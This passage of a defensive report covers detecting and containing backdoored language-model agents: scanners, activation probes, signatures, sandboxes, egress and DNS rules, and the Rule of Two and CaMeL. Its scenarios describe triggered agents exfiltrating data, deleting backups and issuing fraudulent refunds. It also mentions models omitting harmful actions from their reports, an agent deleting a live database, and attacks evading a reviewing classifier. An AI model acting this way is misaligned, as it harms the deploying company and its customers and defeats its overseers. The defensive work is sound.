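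Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It flagged 36 of 41 models trained to give a fixed reply and five of six trained to write insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so few tested, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 20%. The scanner needs the model's files, so it can't check a model that a company can use only through an outside provider's service. It doesn't need the original model, the training data or any knowledge of the trigger or payload.

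A check can find a backdoor without recovering the exact trigger, because many backdoors also respond to something close to it. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. But Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train the model further to ignore inputs that only resemble the trigger.

The researchers did not test any agents. The scanner should be well suited to finding a backdoor that always produces the same terminal command, since Microsoft says it works best when the trigger always produces the same response. But it tries its candidate triggers on simple questions or coding requests, so it could miss a backdoor that also requires a particular tool. It could also miss a backdoor added by editing neurons, because that method doesn't train the whole model on poisoned text and may leave no memorised examples for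 the model to leak.

Triggers based on a topic are also hard to detect. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and it would not have set it off. The test used a single sampling setting and covered only the scanner's first step, so the full scanner might do better.

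### Reading internal activations

Activations are the numbers a model calculates while it processes an input. Unlike weights, they change with each input. Researchers have trained simple classifiers that use activations to detect accurately whether a backdoor is active. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that this method requires prompts that set off the backdoor, which a tester won't normally have.

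*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes backdoored versions of BERT, an older language model, in which a few attention components focused heavily on the trigger. This sign of the backdoor appeared only when the input contained the trigger.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German when the prompt contained a trigger. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks that break a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but they did not necessarily control the switch. Turning off certain other features could suppress it. Removing a feature that recognises the trigger may therefore not disable the backdoor.

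A tester may know which action to fear without knowing what would trigger it. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from the action to meaningful triggers, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They searched for changes to the activations that made the model perform the action, then compared those changes with known features to identify the trigger's subject. This worked on simple demonstration backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. The approach would suit agents, since a company can easily name actions it never wants, such as running a downloaded script.

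### Provenance and signatures

A company can also check where a model came from. A publisher can sign a model by hashing the file and processing the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. A signed record, called a manifest, can also list the model's earlier versions and any fine-tuning. C2PA, a standard developed for photos and other media, now covers models and their training data.

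A valid signature does not show that the model was clean when the publisher signed it, because someone may have poisoned or edited it earlier. An unsigned hash proves even less if it comes from the same place as the file. As Tanveer points out, an attacker who uploads a tampered model can publish a correct hash for it.

A reliable record of a model's provenance makes other checks more useful because it identifies the original model to compare it with. If someone later finds a backdoor in one model, the record also helps companies find others derived from it. Companies should check a model's signature each time they load it, not only when they download it. *AGENTQ* (Liu and Yan, 2026) shows that compressing a model can change whether a backdoor is active, so companies should check the copy they will deploy.

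Zeng and colleagues advise hubs to show a model's provenance and any audit results before people download it, and to warn that passing an audit doesn't guarantee safety. They also advise companies not to treat a model's popularity as evidence that it's safe.

### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Better scanners may not solve the problem completely. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors are impossible to detect with any realistic amount of computing. They studied classifiers. In their example, a bank hires an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it slightly alter any application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it.

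"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that an attacker can hide a backdoor in any classifier from testers who can only give it inputs and look at its answers. The attacker adds a check for a digital signature within the input, which only someone with the secret key can produce. If the signature scheme is secure, no efficient tester can find even one input on which the original and backdoored models give different answers. Someone who inspected the model's weights might still find the check.

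A stronger result applies even when the tester can see the weights and all the training data. Here the attacker uses the correct training method and the correct data, and tampers only with the random numbers that the method starts from. This proof covers two simple kinds of model:

- **Random Fourier features**, which transform the input with randomly chosen waves before fitting a classifier. The proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve Continuous Learning With Errors, the problem of detecting a hidden repeating pattern in noisy data.
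- **Random ReLU networks**, which have a single hidden layer with random weights. The proof assumes that sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables, is similarly hard.

An efficient algorithm for either problem would undermine the corresponding guarantee. Neither proof shows that an attacker can hide a backdoor this well in the weights of a large language model. The detectors described above don't contradict the theory, because the backdoors they found weren't designed to meet its conditions.

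Khilar summarises later work that extends these results. Choudhary and colleagues obtained a similar guarantee for pretrained image models. Bogdanov and colleagues constructed backdoors in a class of deep networks that even a tester with unlimited computing power could not detect from the weights. In all these results, the attacker sets the weights directly. An attacker who can only poison the training data may be more limited. Kaneko argues that a model trained in the ordinary way has to learn to recognise the trigger from examples, so poisoning can't plant a trigger check that is too hard to learn. If that is right, the theoretical limits on detection matter more for tampered checkpoints than for poisoned web pages.

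### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender might be able to remove a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. Huang and colleagues did this with their simulated bank and office agents by adding a harmless second backdoor and then training it away. An older method removes neurons that are inactive on ordinary inputs and then fine-tunes the model to repair any damage. This method would be likely to remove the neurons that Lazarus edits, because the attacker chooses ones the model hardly uses. Zeng and colleagues mentioned this defence but did not test whether it removes the planted command.

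Goldwasser and colleagues considered several general defenses. Training the model a little further doesn't reliably help, because the backdoor based on digital signatures can survive it. Adding random noise to each input can disrupt the attacker's small changes, but the defender has to know roughly how large those changes are. A company could also require mathematical proof that its supplier trained the model correctly. The proof would have to cover the random numbers used in training, and producing it takes much more computing than the training alone. This defense works only if the company can specify the training procedure in advance, which is difficult if it hired the supplier for the supplier's expertise.

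Two of the same researchers later found cases in which removal is provably possible. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare the idea to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them. They illustrate it with a program P that adds numbers modulo n, meaning that it starts again from zero after reaching n, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To calculate x + y, the defender picks a random number u and computes

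P(P(x + u) + P(y − u))

The random number cancels out, so the answer is x + y if all three uses of P are correct, which happens about 61% of the time. An attacker may know that P fails on x + y, but can't predict which sums the defender will ask for. If the defender repeats the process 101 times with new random numbers and takes the most common answer, the chance of an error falls to about 1% or less.

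The method works because addition has a known structure, which lets the defender replace one question with several random ones. The researchers proved similar results for tasks where the correct answers nearly follow a linear or polynomial formula, or a combination of a few simple patterns. They call this preliminary evidence that the approach could work for real models. Choosing an agent's next terminal command has no known structure of this kind, so nobody can yet apply the method to a coding agent.

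## Limiting what a triggered model can do

No available check can prove that a model has no backdoor, so a company also needs software outside the model to enforce limits that hold even if a trigger fires. A developer can write "never download and run a script" in the system message, but to the model this is just more text, and a backdoored model may have learned to run the download anyway. In *SilentCall*, the trigger was a date in the system message. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) calls instructions alone a weak defence and advises companies to use controls that keep working when an agent is mistaken or misaligned. For example, Cohere's sandbox stopped the Qwen upload even though no one knew what had caused it.

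OpenAI suggests judging an agent by its "maximum completed effect", meaning the most serious thing it can finish before someone or something else has to make a decision. This measure suits backdoors well because a company can work it out without knowing how likely the model is to misbehave.

### Permissions and credentials

Least privilege limits an agent to the access its task requires, but a triggered model can still misuse that access. Many agents have far more access than they need. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five other national agencies, gives the example of a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings instead of just those of the person using it. Access can also grow unnoticed. OpenAI points out that an update may let a tool change data it could previously only read.

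Credentials need limits of their own, because an attacker can copy them and use them elsewhere. The Future of Life Institute (2026) warns that many agents hold keys and tokens that never expire, so whoever compromises the agent also gains access to every account the agent can use. If a token expires after 15 minutes, an attacker who copies it has little time to use it. However, a malicious program still running beside the agent may be able to request a new token, just as the agent does.

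A safer arrangement keeps the real credential away from the agent. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes how the web version of Claude Code does this. The agent works in a sandbox that holds only a limited credential for a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that relays its requests. When the agent tries to upload code, the proxy checks that the upload is going to the permitted branch of the project, then adds the real access token and forwards the upload. A triggered model therefore can't leak the real token, but it can still upload bad code to the permitted branch.

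If something goes wrong, the company has to stop the agent and cancel its credentials as separate steps. OpenAI notes that ending a task may leave a token valid in another system, and that cancelling a token doesn't stop work already under way.

### Sandboxes and network rules

Anthropic argues that a sandbox has to restrict an agent's access to both files and the network. A compromised agent with open network access could send out any private keys it can read. If the sandbox restricted only network access, the agent could change the system, escape the sandbox and regain network access.

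Claude Code's sandboxed shell tool has the same gap as Codex's. According to Anthropic's documentation, connected tool servers and the agent's built-in file tools run outside the sandbox, directly on the user's machine. To cover them, the user has to put the whole agent inside the sandbox. Even then, the agent can damage any project folder it can write to, and it can leak any data it can read if it has a way to send data out.

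Egress control limits the addresses an agent can contact, ideally to a short approved list. This blocks downloads from the attacker's own server and most ways of sending data to it. It works less well when the list includes a site where anyone can publish, such as a code-hosting service, because the attacker could host a malicious script and collect stolen files there. A rule that checks only the site's name would allow requests to the attacker's project as well as the company's, so the proxy has to check which account or project each request is for.

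Network rules also have to cover name lookups. Before a computer connects to a website, it looks up the site's numerical address in the domain name system (DNS). Other servers pass the query along until it reaches one that the domain's owner controls. A malicious program can therefore send out a stolen password by looking up a name on the attacker's domain that contains it, even if a firewall blocks the connection itself. The reply can also carry a little data back. To prevent this, a company can block direct lookups from the sandbox and have the proxy look up only names on the approved list.

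### Database safeguards

A database can enforce different permissions for each account. An agent that updates orders needs write access, but a company can let its account change only certain columns in the orders table, and not delete rows or grant access to others. The company can also replace free-form SQL with a few fixed operations, such as "change the delivery address on this order", each of which checks its inputs. None of this stops the agent from putting a wrong value in a field it is allowed to change.

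The company can also delay changes to allow time to catch bad ones. The agent writes each proposed change to a holding table, and a separate program checks it before applying it. That program might reject any change that affects more than ten rows, or mark rows as deleted and erase them a week later. Railway similarly delays deletions by 48 hours. A delay does little to stop a small, plausible change that nobody looks at, and it can't recover money that has already left the bank.

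Backups protect against deletion only if the agent can't delete them too, so they should be under a separate account whose credentials the agent can't reach. Staff should regularly restore one onto a spare machine, because a backup may turn out to be incomplete or take days to load. Keeping some copies for several months helps staff recover from alterations that go unnoticed at first. Separating development databases from live ones, as Replit did after its agent deleted a live one, protects live data while the agent is doing development work.

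Logs can help people notice a harmful action sooner, though they don't prevent it. The harness or proxy should write them rather than the model, since the *SilentCall* models left the harmful upload out of their own accounts of what they had done. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that agents have no write access to logs and that a person review any request to delete one.

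### Human approval

A person who has to approve an action can stop it even if every automatic rule permits it. But people who see many requests soon stop reading them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. This doesn't necessarily mean they are careless, because most of the requests are harmless.

An experiment described in the same post provides stronger evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with the agent, and at one point replaced an ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful, but they knew someone was evaluating them.

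Anthropic also tested a classifier that reviews each action before it runs. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers refused only six of the commands it allowed, so requiring both to approve would have stopped 943 (89.6%), barely more than the classifier alone.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and these commands were meant to be obviously dangerous. A payload that resembles the user's task would be harder to recognise, as it was for the judge in *SilentCall*. Anthropic's classifier at first missed 12% of the attacks that the safety company Apollo Research designed to get past it, and 7% after improvements. A reviewing model also needs to come from a different source than the agent's model, because one trigger might affect both if they run on the same tampered checkpoint. OpenAI advises against relying on a reviewing model alone to prevent an action that must never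 happen automatically.

Human approval probably works better when it is reserved for a few important decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections must be about preferring another approach, not about safety, but they suggest that people read the plans. A useful request would state the action's effect, for example "delete 4,000 customer records from the live database", as well as the command.

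### A support agent meets its trigger

Suppose an online shop with 200,000 customers uses an agent to answer support tickets. The agent has open internet access, a database account with full rights, and a shell for examining files that customers attach. The server also holds a permanent key to the shop's cloud account. The shop downloaded the model from a public hub without knowing that it had a backdoor. From a certain date, the model responds to every ticket by running a command that downloads and executes the attacker's script.

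On that date, the first ticket of the morning sets off the script. It copies the customer database, uses the cloud key to delete the backups, and installs itself so that it restarts whenever the server does. The table shows what the attacker could still do as the shop adds each limit to the ones above it.

| Limit added | What the attacker can still do |
|---|---|
| An instruction not to download scripts | Everything described above |
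| A database account that can read customer records and add refunds, but not delete anything | Copy all 200,000 records, use the cloud key and stay on the server |
| No cloud key, and a database token that works for 15 minutes and only for the customer on the current ticket | Stay on the server and copy each customer's record as their ticket comes in |
| A sandbox that the shop deletes after each ticket | Copy one record per ticket, because the trigger fires again each time |
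| Connections and name lookups only for approved addresses | Nothing, unless an approved site hosts the script |
| No shell | Nothing, because the agent has no tool that can run the command |

The third limit works only if the ticketing system chooses which customer the token covers. If the agent could choose, the script could request a token for every customer in turn.

The network rule alone would have stopped this download, but the other limits matter if the rule has a gap. For example, the approved list might include a public code-hosting site where the attacker has put the script. The script could copy all 200,000 records at once if it had full database rights, but the first four limits would restrict it to one record per ticket. At 300 tickets a day, copying the whole database would take nearly two years, and the shop would have many chances to notice.

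The simplest solution is to remove the shell. The shop could replace it with a tool that only extracts text from attached files. A coding agent usually needs a shell, so its safety depends more on the sandbox and network rules.

#### A harmful write that passes every limit

Now suppose the backdoor has a different payload. The agent is allowed to issue refunds of up to $50 without approval. When a ticket contains a certain harmless-looking phrase, the model issues a $50 refund and records a believable reason. The attacker opens ordinary customer accounts, places small orders and sends tickets containing the phrase.

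None of the limits stops a triggered agent from issuing a small refund to an attacker. The agent needs permission to issue refunds, and its token covers the customer on the ticket, who in this case is the attacker. The model uses no shell and contacts no outside address. The database accepts the new row because it is valid, and a one-hour delay makes no difference if nobody reviews refunds this small. The log records a normal refund. The Future of Life Institute warns of this kind of problem, in which an agent does damage through a series of individually permitted actions.

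The shop can still limit its losses. Suppose that the agent normally issues about 60 refunds a day and the payment software allows no more than 80. If the genuine refunds continue as usual, the most the attacker can take is

(80 − 60) × $50 × days until someone notices

or $7,000 if staff check the accounts once a week. If the attacker's refunds crowd out the genuine ones, the loss could reach 80 × $50 × 7, or $28,000, but customers would soon start to complain.

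A better safeguard is to check each refund against a record that the agent can't change, such as the warehouse's scan of a returned parcel. The payment software would refuse the refund if nothing had come back. Staff would have to handle refunds for lost parcels, since those never produce a scan. The same rule would protect the shop from a customer who talks a model with no hidden trigger into an undeserved refund.

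### Two defences designed for prompt injection

Two of the best-known defences against prompt injection work only partly against backdoors, though companies that already have such defences may expect them to work against both.

#### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) addresses the danger of combining three properties in one agent:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data
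- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside world

Meta advises that an agent have at most two of three properties in a session unless a person or another reliable check supervises it. The properties are exposure to text that an attacker could control, access to something worth stealing or damaging, and a way to act. The reasoning is that an injection attack needs all three.

As Kaplan's demonstration showed, a backdoor may not need the first property. One of Meta's examples is an internal coding agent that can change production systems and runs with little human supervision. To satisfy the rule, its developers filter out text from untrusted authors. This would help against a rare-string trigger that an attacker has to deliver in a web page or support ticket, but not against a date in the system message, a file path that employees use every day, or a researcher's own mention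 of confidential results. The agent could satisfy the rule and still carry out its payload with access to production systems.

A company can adapt the rule by assuming that property A is always present, since the attacker's influence may already be in the weights. Under this much stricter version, an unsupervised agent could have either B or C, but not both. The support agent needs both properties to look up a customer and issue a refund, so a person or an independent check would have to approve its actions.

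Meta describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege and cautions that it doesn't cover threats such as excessive permissions or an agent's own mistakes. Meta never presented the rule as a defence against tampered models.

#### CaMeL

CaMeL, which researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, divides an agent's work between two models. A planning model receives the user's request but no untrusted text, and writes a short program that lists the tool calls to make. A second model extracts the details the program needs from emails, web pages and other untrusted text, but can't call any tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a set of rules before each tool call. An instruction hidden in an email therefore can't add a step to the program.

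This separation also keeps some triggers away from the planning model. A rare string in a web page would reach only the second model, which can't act on it directly. But if the planning model has been tampered with and the trigger is in the user's request or the system message, it can write a harmful tool call into the plan. A second model that has been tampered with could also do damage, for example by extracting the wrong account number from an invoice.

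The rules on tool calls still apply, because ordinary software enforces them. A rule that only employees may receive confidential files would stop a tampered planner from emailing such a file to a stranger. A rule that allows any address in the plan wouldn't stop this, because the planner could have put the attacker's address there. The rules therefore have to rely on something outside the model, such as the company's staff directory. They can't prevent the $50 refund if they permit refunds of that size.

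### The cost of tight limits

Sandboxing can save people work, because the agent no longer has to ask before running commands that can't reach anything important. Anthropic reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% within the company. If attention declines with the number of prompts, as it did among the paid testers, people might read the remaining prompts more carefully, but the 84% figure doesn't measure whether they do.

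Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. Every package source or documentation site the agent needs may require another exception, and each exception is a possible gap in the sandbox.

The effect of tight limits on an agent's usefulness depends heavily on its job. A support agent that repeats the same ten operations might lose almost nothing, while a research agent that has to follow unfamiliar links could become useless under a strict list of approved sites. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in areas such as banking, travel and office work, agents completed 77% of tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it. That result applies to one design and one set of tasks. A company can measure the effect on its own agent by running a sample of its tasks with and without the limits.

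If limits get in the way too often, people switch them off. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 about 5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had created a rule that allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules for programs such as Python that allowed nearly as much. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. A company should therefore enforce its most important limits where individual users can't change them, and make sure ordinary work can continue within those limits.

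### Official guidance for deployers

Government agencies and standards bodies largely agree on which controls agents need, but they pay less attention to the possibility that the model itself is compromised.

The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) co-wrote and announced on 1 May, is the most detailed. The six agencies behind it advise organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access and to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data. They recommend credentials that expire when the job is done, ways to undo an agent's actions, and human approval for steps with serious consequences, such as deleting critical records or sending data out of the network. They also say that the people who design or run the system, rather than the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

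The agencies mention poisoned training data, supply-chain tampering and manipulation of the model, but none of their worked scenarios involves a model with a hidden trigger. The scenarios concern excessive permissions, compromised tools and malicious requests. The agencies also recommend that agents prove cryptographically that they are running the expected, unmodified code. If this check covered the model's weights, it would detect later changes to them, but not a backdoor already in the approved version.

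NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) lists models with intentionally placed backdoors as a separate risk from attacks through data, which include prompt injection and poisoning. NIST also asked the public how to limit an agent's access and undo its actions. In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) report wide agreement that established security practices still apply to agents but need adapting. In November, NIST published a draft of its new taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), and is accepting comments until 18 December. It also plans to adapt its catalogue of security controls for single-agent and multi-agent systems, among other uses.

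In October, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The document is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, although the agencies say some of its advice may apply to deployers. It recommends least privilege, a strict list of permitted network addresses and a monitored gateway for all other necessary traffic. It also advises developers to expect that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the controls.

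The document defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take. A footnote excludes the actions of an intentionally backdoored model as the primary cause of such an incident, because they carry out an attacker's wishes and so count as instructed. The distinction makes sense for classifying incidents, but staff may not know which kind they are dealing with, as with the Qwen upload. A company should therefore stop the agent and preserve the evidence in the same way in both cases.

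OWASP (2025), a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, has a top ten for agents that includes tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, and supply-chain weaknesses. Its examples of supply-chain weaknesses involve components that an agent connects to while running, such as outside tools, rather than tampered weights. A company that follows the list will limit much of what a backdoored model could do, but it might check its tools thoroughly without checking where its model came from.

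### Where to start

A small team without a security specialist should begin with limits that need little upkeep:

1. Remove every tool and credential the agent doesn't need, starting with the shell and any permanent cloud keys.
2. Run the whole agent in a disposable sandbox, with a short list of approved addresses that also governs name lookups.
3. Give it a restricted database account, keep backups under a different account, and try restoring one.
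4. Require human approval only for actions that are hard to reverse, such as large payments and permanent deletions.
5. Store logs where the agent can't alter them, and check them regularly for unfamiliar addresses and unusual numbers of changes.

Limiting what a triggered model can do comes first because it may take only an afternoon and can rule out the worst outcomes. Scanning the model can wait, since current scanners miss many kinds of backdoor and a small team may struggle to interpret an alarm. Choosing a model from a known publisher and checking its signature take much less effort than scanning.

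A large organisation needs the same limits, but may have hundreds of agents set up by different departments. Its order of work is therefore different:

1. List every agent, including its owner, what it can reach and which checkpoint it runs. OpenAI's checklist for security chiefs also starts with an inventory.
2. Build one service that issues short-lived credentials for each task and one monitored gateway for outgoing traffic, so that departments don't have to create their own.
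3. Enforce limits in the systems where damage would occur, such as caps in the payment software and rules in the database.
4. Practise stopping agents, cancelling their credentials and restoring data.
5. Check the provenance of new models, scan them, and have a model from a different source review the agents' riskier actions.

A date trigger can fire in every copy of a checkpoint on the same day, so the organisation should be able to shut down all the copies at once. It should also keep a tested replacement model from another developer for work it can't interrupt.
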